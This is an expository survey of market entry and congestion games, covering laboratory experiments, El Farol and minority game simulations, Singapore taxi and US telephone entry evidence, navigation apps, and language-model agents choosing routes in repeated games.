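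Unequal entry fees also had little effect on the total, although the players who entered were not the ones predicted. The table totals the choices of two groups of 20 players over 100 rounds and compares them with the equilibrium in which the players earn the most.

| Entry fee | Entries in equilibrium | Actual entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 680 | 370 |
| 2 | 480 | 526 |
| 3 | 320 | 361 |
| 4 | 120 | 232 |
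| 5 | 0 | 204 |
| Total | 1,600 | 1,693 |

(Seale and Olson's own table gives 240, 160 and 60 for the equilibrium entries at fees of 2, 3 and 4. These figures appear to cover one group instead of two, so they are doubled here.)

Total entry was only 6 percent above the prediction. But players with the lowest fee entered about half as often as predicted, and those with the highest fee, who were predicted never to enter, entered 204 times.

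### The 2010 prediction competition

Each of these experiments changed one or two features of the game. Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth instead drew games at random, so that nobody could choose games that favored a particular theory. They then invited other researchers to predict how people would play.

The games had four players. As Erev, Ert and Roth (2010) explain in *A Choice Prediction Competition for Market Entry Games*, an entrant received

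10 − kE + G,

where E was the number of entrants, k was a whole number from 2 to 7 and G was the result of a gamble with an average of about zero. Staying out paid a smaller gamble that also averaged zero. In a pure equilibrium all four players enter if k is 2, and only one enters if k is 6 or 7.

The organizers first ran 40 such games, each lasting 50 rounds, with 120 students at Harvard. The students did not know the payoff rule. After every round they saw what they had earned and what the other choice would have paid. The organizers published these results, and competitors had until September 2010 to submit a computer program that would predict the results of 40 new games. The programs had to predict how often players entered, how much they earned and how often they changed their choice, in the first 25 rounds and in the last 25.

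Equilibrium did well when the gambles were small. In two games in which no gamble could win or lose as much as 10, the predicted entry rate was 50 percent and the actual rates were between 50 and 60 percent. It did worse as the gambles grew. Two games with the same equilibrium show the direction of the errors:

| | Frequent small loss, rare large gain | Frequent small gain, rare large loss |
|---|---|---|
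| Gamble | 10% chance of +70, otherwise −8 | 90% chance of +9, otherwise −80 |
| Entry rate in the pure equilibrium | 75% | 75% |
| Entry rate, first 25 rounds | 42% | 80% |
| Entry rate, last 25 rounds | 48% | 73% |

Players behaved as if the rare result would not happen, whereas people in the winner-take-all experiment gave small probabilities too much weight. The findings differ because the winner-take-all players knew the rules and could work out their chances, while the students at Harvard had to learn the odds from their own results, which seldom included the rare one.

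In one of the worst cases, k was 6, and the gamble paid 20 with a probability of 82 percent and lost 90 otherwise. In a pure equilibrium, only one of the four players should enter, but on average 2.5 entered in the first 25 rounds and 2.2 in the last 25. Even if all four entered, each would gain 6 in most rounds and lose 104 in the others, so most rounds lacked the poor payoff that usually signals an overcrowded market.

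The organizers also published several models for competitors to build on. The next table shows how well five of them fitted the first 40 games, with figures from Erev, Ert and Roth's correction (2010). The score is the squared error divided by the chance variation in the data, so a perfect model would score about 1.

| Model | Entry, first 25 rounds | Entry, last 25 rounds | All six measures |
|---|---|---|---|
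| Pure equilibrium | 26.5 | 21.6 | 33.4 |
| Symmetric equilibrium | 29.6 | 25.1 | 24.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.6 | 16.4 | 11.7 |
| Stochastic fictitious play | 5.9 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Inertia, sampling and weighting (I-SAW) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The comparison somewhat favors the learning models, because the organizers tuned them to these 40 games and equilibrium has no parameters to tune. But I-SAW also predicted the new games reasonably well, which tuning did not guarantee.

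In each round of I-SAW, a player sometimes experiments, entering with a fixed probability. Otherwise the player often repeats the last choice, which is more likely when recent results have been unsurprising. The rest of the time, the player compares the two options using a few remembered rounds and chooses the one that looks better.

Players differ in whether they remember one, two or three rounds, and the most recent round is more likely than others to be among them. Each player averages the payoffs in this small sample and combines the result with the average over all past rounds. Players also differ in how much weight they give each average.

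Small samples explain why people neglected rare events. If a large loss occurs in 10 percent of rounds, three rounds picked at random will include no large loss 73 percent of the time. A player who relies on three such rounds will usually think entering is safer than it is. A player who kept a running average of every payoff, as in the reinforcement and fictitious play models in the table, would eventually give the loss its proper weight.

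Twenty-two teams entered the competition. The winners, four researchers from National Taiwan University, changed only one part of I-SAW. In their version, described in *Bounded Memory, Inertia, Sampling and Weighting Model for Market Entry Games*, players draw the small sample from the last six rounds instead of the whole game. Their model scored 1.02 on the new games, while the original I-SAW scored 1.17.

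*Results of Games 1st choice prediction competition* (2010) concludes that models based on small samples had a large advantage over models based on running averages. It also concludes that people learned in market entry games much as they did in earlier experiments in which each person chose alone between gambles, so the best models for the two settings were closely related.

The second conclusion suggests that these players did not think much about their opponents and treated the market as another gamble whose odds they had to discover. This was enough to bring total entry close to equilibrium when the gambles were small, because a crowded market paid noticeably less. With large gambles, the same way of learning led most players to make the same mistake, and predicting total entry then required a model of how individuals learn.

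### Why other players did not correct the errors

The failures differ in what kept other players from offsetting the error.

| Source of the error | Where it appeared | Why others did not offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bias | Contests of skill, winner-take-all markets | Too few players were free of the bias |
| Payoffs that do not simply fall with entry | Markets with a threshold | A lone entrant would have paid a penalty |
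| Missing or misleading feedback | First rounds, games with rare large gains or losses | Players could not see what the better choice was |

Some experiments belong in more than one row. Camerer and Lovallo's players shared a bias and never saw their ranks during play, so more feedback might have helped them. In the prediction competition, misleading feedback created a shared bias, because most players drew the same wrong lesson from a run of ordinary rounds.

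Practice quickly corrected entry in the basic game, but 20 rounds did not remove the excess entry in the winner-take-all market. When there was a threshold, practice moved entry further from the prediction.

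## Simulations and experiments in which the average is right but turnout swings

In the winner-take-all market and the contests of skill, average entry was wrong. A group can also do badly when its average is right. If a market has room for ten and the group alternates between five entrants and fifteen, the average is ten, but the market is half empty in one round and overcrowded in the next.

### The El Farol bar

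Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, simulated 100 people who decide each week whether to go to a bar modeled on El Farol in Santa Fe. An evening there is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people come. The people do not communicate and know only how many came in past weeks.

No single forecast can work for everyone, because if they all expect a quiet evening, they all go, and the forecast is wrong. Arthur therefore gave each person a different set of simple forecasting rules, drawn at random from a large pool. Suppose that 35 people came last week, 22 the week before and 76 five weeks ago. People who expect the same number as last week or two weeks ago will go, while those who expect the same number as five weeks ago, or last week's number reflected around 50 (which is 65), will stay home. Each person tracks the accuracy of all their rules and follows the one that has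 been most accurate so far.

Average attendance always converged to 60. At any time, about 60 percent of the rules in use forecast fewer than 60 people and 40 percent forecast more, although the rules in each group kept changing. The same proportions form a mixed equilibrium if the problem is treated as a forecasting game, so equilibrium predicted the average.

Arthur's plot of the first 100 weeks shows attendance swinging above and below 60 throughout. The model had no randomness after Arthur assigned the rules, so the swings came from people reacting to past attendance. In a pure equilibrium, attendance would stay constant. Arthur did not measure the size of the swings, so his results can't be compared with the standard deviation of 4.9 for 100 people who each go with probability 0.6.

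Arthur explained that average turnout is right because swings in the forecasts correct themselves. If 70 percent of the rules in use forecast a crowd for a while, only about 30 people would come. Rules that forecast turnout near 30 would then prove accurate, so more people would use them and go.

*Shedding light on El Farol* (Challet, Marsili and Ottino, 2003) gives a simpler explanation. A rule picked at random from all possible rules is about equally likely to forecast any attendance from 0 to 100, so it forecasts fewer than 60 about 60 percent of the time. People who followed such rules would fill the bar to capacity on average without learning anything. Challet and colleagues call this convergence trivial and think the interesting question is whether people can reduce the swings, because empty seats and excess customers are both wasteful even if they balance over time.

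Their own simulations show that learning can correct average attendance while making the swings worse. The bar had 60 seats, and the customers' strategies called for going half the time, so 120 customers would fill it on average without any learning. When customers based their choices on only the last two weeks, average attendance stayed close to 60 for a range of group sizes around 120. But within that range, they wasted more capacity than customers who went at random.

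### The minority game

To study the swings, Challet and Zhang (1997), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, reduced the bar problem to the minority game, in which the players on the less crowded of two sides each win a point. The players remember only which side won in the last few rounds. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible history. This is one of Challet and Zhang's strategies for players who remember three rounds:

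| Winning side in the last three rounds | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side to choose next | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a memory of M rounds, there are 2^M possible histories. A strategy specifies one of two choices for each history, so there are 2^(2^M) possible strategies. That is 256 for a memory of three rounds and more than four billion for a memory of five.

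Each player starts with a few randomly assigned strategies. After every round, the player gives a point to each strategy that would have picked the winning side, whether or not they used it. In the next round, they follow the strategy with the most points.

Challet and Zhang ran the game with 1,001 players. The number on each side fluctuated around half, and the fluctuations were smaller when the players remembered ten rounds than when they remembered six.

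Savit, Manuca and Riolo (1997), in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, measured this effect systematically. In one set of simulations, 101 players with two strategies each played 10,000 rounds per run. Average turnout was generally close to half the group, as equilibrium predicts, regardless of how long the players' memory was.

The symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which every player tosses a fair coin, is the natural benchmark for the variation in turnout. With 101 players, its standard deviation would be 5.0. Turnout varied much more than this when players had very short memories. It varied least when they remembered six rounds, with a standard deviation below 5.0. With longer memories, the standard deviation slowly rose toward 5.0.

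The best memory length depends on the number of players. Savit and colleagues found that the variance per player depends almost entirely on the number of possible histories divided by the number of players, and is lowest when this ratio is about one half. A memory of six rounds gives 64 histories, or 0.63 for each of 101 players. With 1,001 players, a memory of about nine rounds brings the ratio close to one half.

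### Why having few strategies makes the swings worse

Suppose the players have short memories and a particular history comes up for the first time. They have no reason to favor either side, so they divide roughly in half. Say side 1 wins by a small margin, so every strategy that chose side 1 after this history gains a point.

When the same history comes up again, players prefer the strategies that pick side 1. Each player has two random strategies, so about three quarters of the players have at least one that picks side 1, and only the rest choose side 0. About 76 of 101 players therefore crowd onto side 1 and lose. The strategies that pick side 0 now gain a point, which cancels the earlier advantage, and the players divide roughly in half again the next time this history comes up.

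In the crowded round only about 25 players win, compared with an average of 46 if everyone tossed a coin. Each player has responded sensibly to the record, but because they all respond to the same record in the same way, together they overshoot instead of offsetting the error.

When players have short memories, the standard deviation of turnout grows in proportion to the size of the group, so adding players doesn't reduce the swings as a percentage of the group. If each player tossed a coin instead, the standard deviation would grow only with the square root of the group's size, and the percentage swings would shrink as the group grew.

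Players with longer memories can differ more from one another. *The minority game* explains the resulting drop in variation in terms of pairs of opposite strategies. If as many players use a strategy as use its opposite, their choices cancel exactly in every round. When memories are short, there are few possible histories, and too many players use the same strategy while too few use its opposite. With very many histories, hardly any two players have related strategies, and they behave almost like independent coin-tossers. Between these extremes, enough players use opposite strategies to bring the variation below the coin-tossing level.

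This also explains why the number of histories matters more than the much larger number of strategies. Two tables that differ for only one of eight histories count as different strategies, but players who use them nearly always do the same thing.

Challet and Zhang showed the importance of variety in another way, by repeatedly replacing the worst player with a copy of the best. When one of the copy's strategies was new, the fluctuations shrank over time. When the copies were exact, all the players eventually had the same strategies, and the waste was enormous because a strategy that had been the best when few players had it was no longer any good when they all did.

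*Competition, efficiency and collective behavior in the "El Farol" bar model* reports a similar effect within a single population. When players had many strategies available, those with access to the top-scoring ones did worse than the rest because they crowded together. The others played more or less at random and profited from it.

Giving each player more strategies does not add the kind of variety that reduces swings in turnout. In Challet and Zhang's simulations, players with more strategies generally did worse because they switched more often. Some randomness in choosing among strategies reduces the swings in the crowded case, because players are less likely to overreact when they don't all switch to the latest winning strategy.

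### Minority games with people

Human players do better than the simulated players with short memories. *A Laboratory Experiment on the Minority Game* (Bottazzi and Devetag, 2003) reports experiments in which fixed groups of five played for 100 rounds. The experimenters varied how many past results players could see and whether they learned what the others had chosen.

The average is not very informative in this game, because the two sides are identical and almost any unbiased behavior divides the players evenly in the long run. The number of winners is more informative. At most two of the five players can win in each round, and if everyone tossed a coin, there would be 1.56 winners per round on average.

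Bottazzi and Devetag (2002), in *Coordination and self-organization in minority games*, report that groups in every treatment were more efficient on average than the symmetric mixed equilibrium predicts. The players therefore divided more evenly than in that equilibrium, though not perfectly, as they would in a pure equilibrium. In the crowded simulations, by contrast, the division was less even than the mixed equilibrium predicts.

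Many of the players tended to repeat their last choice. Bottazzi and Devetag (2007), in *Competition and Coordination in Experimental Minority Games*, found that players' choices depended more on their own past choices than on which side had won. The simulated players, by contrast, responded only to the winning side, so they were prone to switch to it together. Inertia limits the swings because some players repeat their last choice instead of switching with the others.

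Groups were no more efficient when players saw each other's individual choices, but they apparently were when players saw the results of more than one past round. In Duffy and Hopkins's market entry game, by contrast, only groups that saw who had entered reached a lasting pure equilibrium. The difference may come from the payoffs. In the market entry game, a player who sees that the market is full does better to stay out. In a five-player minority game with two players on each side, the fifth player loses either way and so has no reason to settle on a side.

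### Two roads

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, tested larger groups for longer. In each session, 18 students at the University of Bonn chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. A trip took 6 + 2n units of time on the main road and 12 + 3n on the side road, where n is the number of drivers on that road. A driver earned 40 points minus the travel time.

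If 12 drivers take the main road and 6 take the side road, the travel time on both roads is 30 and everyone earns 10. Nobody can gain by switching, so any such split is a pure equilibrium, whichever drivers take each road. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each driver takes the main road with probability 0.68.

In six sessions, the drivers learned only the travel time on the road they had taken. In the other six, they learned the times on both roads.

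| | Average number on the side road | Standard deviation between rounds | Drivers changing roads per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibrium with fixed roles | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Symmetric mixed equilibrium | 5.72 | 1.98 | 7.8 |
| Drivers who saw their own road's time | 5.98 | 1.78 | 4.8 |
| Drivers who saw both roads' times | 6.06 | 1.67 | 4.3 |

The pure equilibrium predicted the average almost perfectly but not the variation. The mixed equilibrium predicted the variation better, but the standard deviation was lower than it predicted in every session and drivers changed roads much less often than it implies, so Selten and colleagues rejected it. The fluctuations lasted until the end of all 12 sessions, so 200 rounds were not enough for the drivers to settle into fixed roles.

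These fluctuations lowered the group's payoff. If 8 drivers take the side road instead of 6, their trip takes 36, while the other 10 drivers need 26. The gain on one road does not make up for the loss on the other, because more drivers than usual are on the slow one. Under this payoff rule, the group loses an average of 5 points a round for each unit of variance. With an average of 6 on the side road, the group would therefore lose about 16 of its 180 points to the observed variation when drivers saw one travel time, and about 14 when they saw both.

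Showing drivers the travel times on both roads reduced the fluctuations by a small but statistically significant amount. Selten and colleagues suggest that drivers who saw only their own travel time sometimes took the other road just to find out how long it took.

Drivers who changed roads more often earned less in every session. Challet and Zhang had found the same pattern among their simulated players. The pattern suggests that drivers could not profit from what they had learned about the previous round, though it doesn't prove that switching caused the losses.

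One reason may be that drivers drew opposite conclusions from the same experience. About 44 percent tended to change roads after a bad trip. Another 14 percent tended to change after a good one, as if they expected the good road to attract a crowd. The remaining 42 percent did not clearly fit either pattern. The two habits partly cancel, as opposite strategies do in the minority game, which helps explain why the swings were smaller than they would be if each driver chose independently at random.

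Selten and colleagues reproduced the main results with a reinforcement model in which every simulated driver started out the same and some developed each habit through experience. But only one of the 12,100 combinations of starting values they searched matched the data on all six of their measures.

### A crowded bar in the laboratory

Kirman, Laisney and Pezanis-Christou (2018), in *Exploration vs Exploitation, Impulse Balance Equilibrium, and a Specification Test*, tested the El Farol problem in a laboratory with 240 students in Spain, who played in groups of ten for 150 rounds. The bar had room for six. In the simplest version, players who stayed out always earned 400 points. Those who entered earned 800 if no more than six players entered and nothing if more did.

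Kirman and colleagues wanted to compare equilibrium with rival theories. One of these, impulse balance equilibrium, resembles a theory of regret. After each round, players compare what they earned with what the other choice would have paid. Someone who stayed away from a bar with room feels an impulse to go next time, and someone who went to a crowded bar feels an impulse to stay away. Losses relative to the safe option count double. The theory predicts that players will enter at the rate where the two impulses balance.

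With the payoffs above, players enter with probability 0.607 in the symmetric mixed equilibrium and about 0.68 under Kirman and colleagues' version of impulse balance. Players in the four groups that played with these payoffs entered 62.4 percent of the time, an average of 6.24 entrants, which is closer to the mixed equilibrium.

Other groups played with higher payoffs, or with payoffs that first rose and then fell as more players entered. Average entry was consistent with the symmetric mixed equilibrium in 16 of the 24 sessions. In seven of the other eight, fewer players entered than the equilibrium predicts, mostly when payoffs were high.

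Their tests concern average entry and the entry rates of individual players, not how much turnout varied between rounds. The mixed equilibrium also predicts that variation. With an entry probability of 0.607, average turnout is 6.07 and the standard deviation is 1.54. So even when the players follow the equilibrium perfectly, more than six enter in 40 percent of rounds, and everyone who enters in those rounds earns nothing.

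Average entry could not show which theory was better, because Kirman and colleagues allowed the weight on losses to vary, and adjusting that weight lets impulse balance fit any average entry rate. They therefore dropped the assumption that all players enter equally often and tested whether each theory could account for the differences between individuals. They rejected impulse balance in all 24 sessions and a model equivalent to quantal response equilibrium in 17.

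### When exceeding capacity is costly

Players in the standard market entry game can ignore variation in turnout if they care only about average earnings. This no longer holds if harm rises steeply once demand passes capacity, as it does for a bridge with a weight limit or a computer network that fails under too much traffic.

The table shows what would happen at a bar with a capacity of 60 if attendance averaged exactly 60 and was roughly normally distributed. The last column gives the average attendance at which the bar would exceed its capacity on only one night in 100.

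| Standard deviation | Nights with more than 60 | Nights with more than 70 | Nights with more than 80 | Average needed for one crowded night in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46% | 2% | Almost none | 49 |
| 10 | 48% | 15% | 2% | 37 |
| 15 | 49% | 24% | 9% | 26 |

When average demand equals capacity, the system is over its limit almost half the time, however small the variation, but more variation takes it further over. If the harm grows with the square of the excess, a standard deviation of 15 causes about nine times as much harm as one of 5.

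A system that can exceed its capacity only rarely therefore needs average demand well below that capacity, by a margin that depends on how much demand varies. The bar could safely fill about four fifths of its places on average if attendance had a standard deviation of 5, but fewer than half if the standard deviation were 15. A forecaster who knows only that average demand will equal capacity can't tell which case applies.

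Equilibrium can produce some of this margin without a planner. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) gives a crowded evening its own penalty, separate from the benefit of an uncrowded one. If the penalty equals the benefit, average attendance in the symmetric mixed equilibrium is about 60, and the bar is overcrowded on about 47 percent of nights. If the penalty is nine times the benefit, people go less often, so average attendance falls to about 54 and the bar is overcrowded on about 9 percent of nights.

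However, people leave this margin below 60 only because they would suffer from the crowd themselves. If a crowded bar mainly keeps the neighbors awake, its customers have no reason to go less often, and average attendance stays near 60.

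## Evidence from real markets

Singapore's taxi trade in 2014 resembled the laboratory game more closely than most real markets do. The government regulated fares, so every driver earned the same for the same trip, and passengers could not favor one driver over another. A driver without a passenger had to choose where in the city to look for one, and each extra empty taxi in a district made the search harder for the rest.

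Xia and Chong (2021), in *No Magic for Market Entry in the Field*, tested whether taxi drivers spread across the city as equilibrium predicts. They found that some districts persistently attracted too many taxis.

### Taxis in Singapore

Xia and Chong had three months of data from 2,728 taxis, about a tenth of the city's fleet. The data gave each taxi's location every 15 seconds and showed whether it was free. Earlier researchers mostly had records of paid trips, which do not show where drivers go when their taxis are empty. Xia and Chong treated 28 planning districts and the airport as 29 separate markets. In their analysis, a driver makes an entry decision after dropping off a passenger and again every five minutes until the next one gets in.

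In equilibrium, an hour's work should pay about the same in every district, with differences no larger than the cost of driving between them. Xia and Chong estimated that an extra hour added between S$2.10 and S$8.20 to a driver's earnings, depending on the district. In June, an hour paid S$8.77 in one district and between S$3.79 and S$6.12 in four of its neighbors, although moving from those neighbors to the better-paid district cost no more than S$2. The gaps did not shrink over the three months.

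This comparison credits a trip's earnings to the district where it began, even if the trip left the driver somewhere quiet. Xia and Chong therefore also worked backward from the end of each shift to find the best choice at every decision, accounting for the chance of finding a passenger, the likely fare and the passenger's likely destination.

Of 3.9 million decisions, only 32 percent were the best available. About half cost the driver less than S$1, but the losses added up to an average of S$46 a shift, or 17 percent of what the driver could have earned.

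Singapore differs from the laboratory in the size of the losses. The 32 percent figure alone does not set it apart, because laboratory players also made many choices that were not optimal. When total entry is close to equilibrium, all the options in use pay about the same, so a wrong choice costs little. Drivers could lose S$46 a shift only because taxis were badly distributed across the city.

However, S$46 is what one driver could gain if the others carried on as before. If every driver followed the same advice, the better districts would fill up and much of the gain would disappear. The calculation may also overstate the gain, because it uses the highest of many estimated payoffs, and the highest estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

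At the airport, for example, too few drivers who dropped off a passenger stayed to wait for another, even though trips from there were longer than from any other district. Xia and Chong cite a separate analysis of the same data in which drivers who left earned S$4.40 less on average than those who stayed. The long line of taxis seems to have put off the drivers who left, and they did not allow for the longer trips.

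Xia and Chong attribute the losses to drivers' lack of market knowledge. They used the share of working time each driver spent in each district in April to predict losses in May and June. If a driver had spent an extra 10 percent of working time in the district that was the best choice for a given decision in May or June, the expected loss was lower by S$0.41, about a quarter of the average loss per decision.

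About 85 percent of decisions fitted only the lowest level of the cognitive hierarchy model, in which drivers pick a nearby district at random, so strategic thinking did not seem to help. Drivers had little reason to think harder about their rivals because the better-paying districts were unlikely to become overcrowded.

The evidence for market knowledge is weaker than the evidence for the losses. Adding market knowledge to the statistical model raised the share of variation explained from 4.5 to only 7.8 percent. Time spent in a district may also reflect habit. A driver who always works in one district will be right whenever that district is the best, even without knowing anything about the others.

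### New telephone companies

A company that has built a telephone network in the wrong city can't withdraw as easily as a taxi driver can leave a crowded district. *Who thinks about the competition?* (Goldfarb and Xiao, 2010) studies the companies that entered local telephone markets after the US Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened them to competition. In 1998, an average of 25 companies had permission to operate in each of 234 mid-sized cities. An average of only two had entered each city, but the number ranged from none to 18. One company's networks took between six and 18 months to build, so a company could commit to a city long before it knew how many rivals it would have there.

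Companies tended to enter cities with fewer competitors if their chief executives had more industry experience, a degree in economics or business, or a degree from a highly selective college. Goldfarb and Xiao interpreted this pattern using a modified version of the cognitive hierarchy model. In their version, companies at the lowest level enter any city that would be profitable if they had it to themselves, rather than choosing at random. Companies one level up expect all of these rivals to enter, so they usually stay out. Companies that reason further enter at rates between these two.

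Goldfarb and Xiao could not observe how managers reasoned, so they inferred it from which cities the managers' companies entered. If most managers reason no more than one step, some companies will be very likely to enter a given city and others very unlikely, whereas the companies' chances will be more alike if most managers reason further. Goldfarb and Xiao let the average number of steps depend on the manager's background and the type of company, and looked for the values that best explained 5,906 decisions to enter a city or stay out.

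The average was 2.59 steps of reasoning, compared with the 1.5 that fits many laboratory games. This implies that in a typical city 7.5 percent of companies ignored the competition and another 19 percent assumed that all their rivals ignored it.

Companies estimated to reason more deeply were more likely to survive. One additional step of reasoning was associated with a 35-percentage-point higher chance of still being in the industry directory in 2002, but a full step is about two thirds of the difference between the lowest and highest companies. The 35-point figure is also imprecise because there were only 96 companies, and depth of reasoning explained only 5 percent of the variation in survival.

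Goldfarb and Xiao found that among companies that had entered a city, those with more experienced or better-educated managers were no more likely to survive. This suggests that these managers' advantage lay in choosing where to enter, not in running their companies better afterward. They may have reasoned better about their rivals, but Goldfarb and Xiao could not rule out that the managers had inside information about them.

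By 2002, after many companies had failed, the estimated average had risen to 4.35 steps. Goldfarb and Xiao take this as a sign that the industry was moving toward equilibrium. But by then companies could see where their rivals were, so they could avoid them with less reasoning. The average may also have risen because the weaker companies failed, even if the survivors learned little. In the laboratory, by contrast, players who lose money stay in the group and can change their behavior.

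### New firms that fail

Laferrière and colleagues cite a study of US manufacturing in which 61.5 percent of new plants closed within five years and 79.6 percent within ten. In more recent official figures for US businesses in general, about a third survived ten years. The kind of overconfidence Camerer and Lovallo found could lead too many people to start firms, but a high failure rate does not prove that the founders were mistaken to enter.

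Suppose that starting a firm costs $100,000 and that four out of five firms fail and lose the full amount. If the fifth makes a profit of $600,000 after costs, the average founder gains $40,000. If it makes only $300,000, the average founder loses $20,000. The failure rate is 80 percent in both cases, but founders who care about average earnings would do better to stay out only in the second.

The same is true of the winner-take-all game. In its pure equilibria, three players enter and two earn nothing, so two thirds of entrants fail even though each made the right choice given the odds.

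Closure is also an imperfect measure of failure. Of the telephone companies operating in 1998, 57 percent had disappeared from the industry directory by 2002, but Goldfarb and Xiao found public evidence of failure for only 33 percent. Some of the others may have moved into another business.

Earnings are more informative because they can be compared with what founders would have made elsewhere. Barton Hamilton, cited by Laferrière and colleagues, found in 2000 that most people who became self-employed could expect to earn less than in a paid job, and with more risk. But some may have accepted lower earnings to be their own boss.

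Wu and Knott (2006) found excess entry in markets where entrepreneurs were very uncertain about their own ability but demand was fairly predictable. This fits overconfidence better than a general taste for risk, which should also attract people to markets with unpredictable demand.

### Why equilibrium is hard to test in the field

Researchers set the market's capacity and the payoff for staying out in an experiment, but they can usually observe neither in a real market. If six firms enter a city and two close, the city may have had room for only four, or it may have had room for all six and two were badly run.

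Many economists estimate a market's capacity by assuming that entry is in equilibrium. When they see four firms in a city, they infer that a fourth firm could expect to profit there but a fifth could not. With data from enough cities, they can estimate how profits depend on population and competition. But if six firms had entered that city by mistake, the same reasoning would imply that it had room for six. This method cannot test whether entry matches equilibrium because it assumes equilibrium to work out the capacity.

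Fréchette, Lizzeri and Salz (2018), in *Frictions in a Competitive, Regulated Market*, used an equilibrium model of New York's taxis to simulate changes such as allowing more taxis or matching them to passengers differently. According to Xia and Chong, this and other earlier taxi studies assumed that drivers always made the best entry decision. The results from Singapore suggest that such models may make wrong predictions where drivers search badly.

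Goldfarb and Xiao had to assume the cognitive hierarchy model in place of equilibrium, and they acknowledge that they could not test the model directly against Nash equilibrium. Other economists, including Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), have worked on methods for estimating games in which players' beliefs are not in equilibrium.

The taxi study largely avoids the problem because a driver's main alternative to searching one district is searching another, and Xia and Chong could estimate earnings in all of them. But they had to assume that drivers care only about money. Some drivers may prefer to work near home, but if preferences vary, others should still be willing to move to the better-paying districts.

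### Differences from the laboratory

Both real markets differed from the standard game in ways that could keep total entry away from equilibrium.

| | Standard laboratory game | Singapore taxis | US telephone companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | After each round | Within minutes, but only on the driver's own search | Months or years after the decision |
| Cost of leaving | None | A short drive | Much of the cost of a network |
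| Number of possible rivals | Known | Unknown and always changing | Roughly known from state licenses |
| Differences in skill | No effect on payoffs | No effect on fares, but drivers' knowledge varied | Potentially large |

Slow feedback and costly exit may explain the telephone companies' losses, but they can't explain the taxi drivers' mistakes. Not knowing the market's capacity isn't enough to explain those mistakes either, because Duffy and Hopkins's players with limited information didn't know it, and their total entry still came close to equilibrium.

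Those players faced the same two options 100 times, whereas taxi drivers had far more to learn. A typical shift of about seven and a half hours contains 15 half-hour periods. If conditions changed only that often, a driver would face 435 combinations of time and place across 29 districts. Drivers averaged about 1,440 search decisions each in three months, or only about three per combination. Conditions also differed between weekdays and weekends. Laboratory players who faced a changing capacity had an easier task, because the experimenters usually announced the capacity.

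### Drivers who follow an app

Navigation apps could remove much of this ignorance, since they collect traffic data from across a city and choose routes automatically. In simulations reported in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017), travel times on alternative routes became more equal as more drivers used apps, and traffic reached a Nash equilibrium when about 17 percent of drivers used them. But the apps did this by sending more cars onto roads that were not built for them. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated recommendations from several popular services and found that wider use concentrated the recommended routes on fewer roads.

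*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment by Google in ten US cities. The experiment covered roughly 100 often-congested stretches of road in each city. On alternate days, Google Maps steered drivers away from these stretches if another route would take about as long.

The change affected fewer than 2 percent of the trips Google observed. Speeds rose by about 2 percent on the chosen stretches and by about 0.35 percent across all affected roads, including those that took the extra traffic.

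This is good evidence that coordinating a few drivers can reduce congestion, but it does not show whether traffic was in equilibrium beforehand, because coordination can help even in equilibrium. In the pure equilibrium of Selten and colleagues' two-road experiment, each of the 18 trips takes 30 units of time. Moving one driver from the main road to the side road would reduce total travel time from 540 to 539, but that driver's trip would take 33 instead of 30, so nobody would choose to switch alone.

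## Language-model agents in repeated congestion games

A language-model agent is a program that describes a situation to a language model, such as GPT or Gemini, and carries out the action the model chooses. Since 2025, researchers have had groups of these agents play congestion games for many rounds. Each agent chooses alone, usually knowing only the rules and some past results, whereas Google Maps could spread drivers over several roads because one company was advising all of them.

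The average total was close to equilibrium in some experiments and far from it in others. The result depended heavily on the prompt, the text that gives the model the rules, its goal and the history of play.

### Two routes

In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) gave 18 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a game that Rapoport and colleagues had tested on people in 2009. In each of 40 rounds, the agents chose between two identical routes. Each agent had 400 points for the trip, which cost 210 points plus 10 for every agent on the route. In a pure equilibrium, nine agents take each route and everyone keeps 100 points.

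Goodyear and colleagues ran eight versions that differed only in how they presented earlier rounds. Agents received either a full transcript, including their own replies, or a short summary. They saw either their payoffs or their regret, meaning how much more they would have earned on the best route. They also saw either everyone's choices or only their own.

In seven of the eight versions, between 8.7 and 9.4 agents took the first route on average, compared with 9.02 people. But as in the minority game, the average is not very informative when the options are identical. In single rounds, agents with transcripts split far from evenly, with an average of about 15 percent of the drivers, or fewer than three of the 18, on the emptier route. With summaries, the figure was about 40 percent, or roughly seven drivers. If all 18 chose by coin toss, the emptier route would average 7.3 drivers, so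 even the agents with summaries spread out only about as well as they would have by chance.

The swings lowered the agents' scores. If 15 drivers take one route and three take the other, they keep an average of 60 points instead of 100. The written reasoning of agents with transcripts suggests that they often considered only the previous round. Some agents that saw everyone's choices predicted which route the others would take and then took the same one.

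When Goodyear and colleagues added a shortcut connecting the two routes, the averages also departed from equilibrium. The shortcut saves a driver at least 30 points whatever the others do, so in equilibrium all 18 drivers use it, even though this leaves everyone worse off than if it did not exist. An average of 14.8 out of 18 people had used it. Among the GPT-4o agents, the average ranged from 4.7 to 17.7, depending only on how the history was presented. Summarizing the history and presenting it in terms of regret generally brought the average closer to 18.

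In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), by contrast, the number of agents on each of two routes to work soon settled where both trips took equally long. Forty agents chose a route each day for 20 days. On the first day they all took the route that was quicker when empty, and some then moved to the other. Once the numbers had settled, the agents kept to their routes, because switching would have made their own trips longer. The individual choices, as well as the total, had reached a pure equilibrium, which the human drivers in Selten and colleagues' two-road experiment did not reach in 200 rounds.

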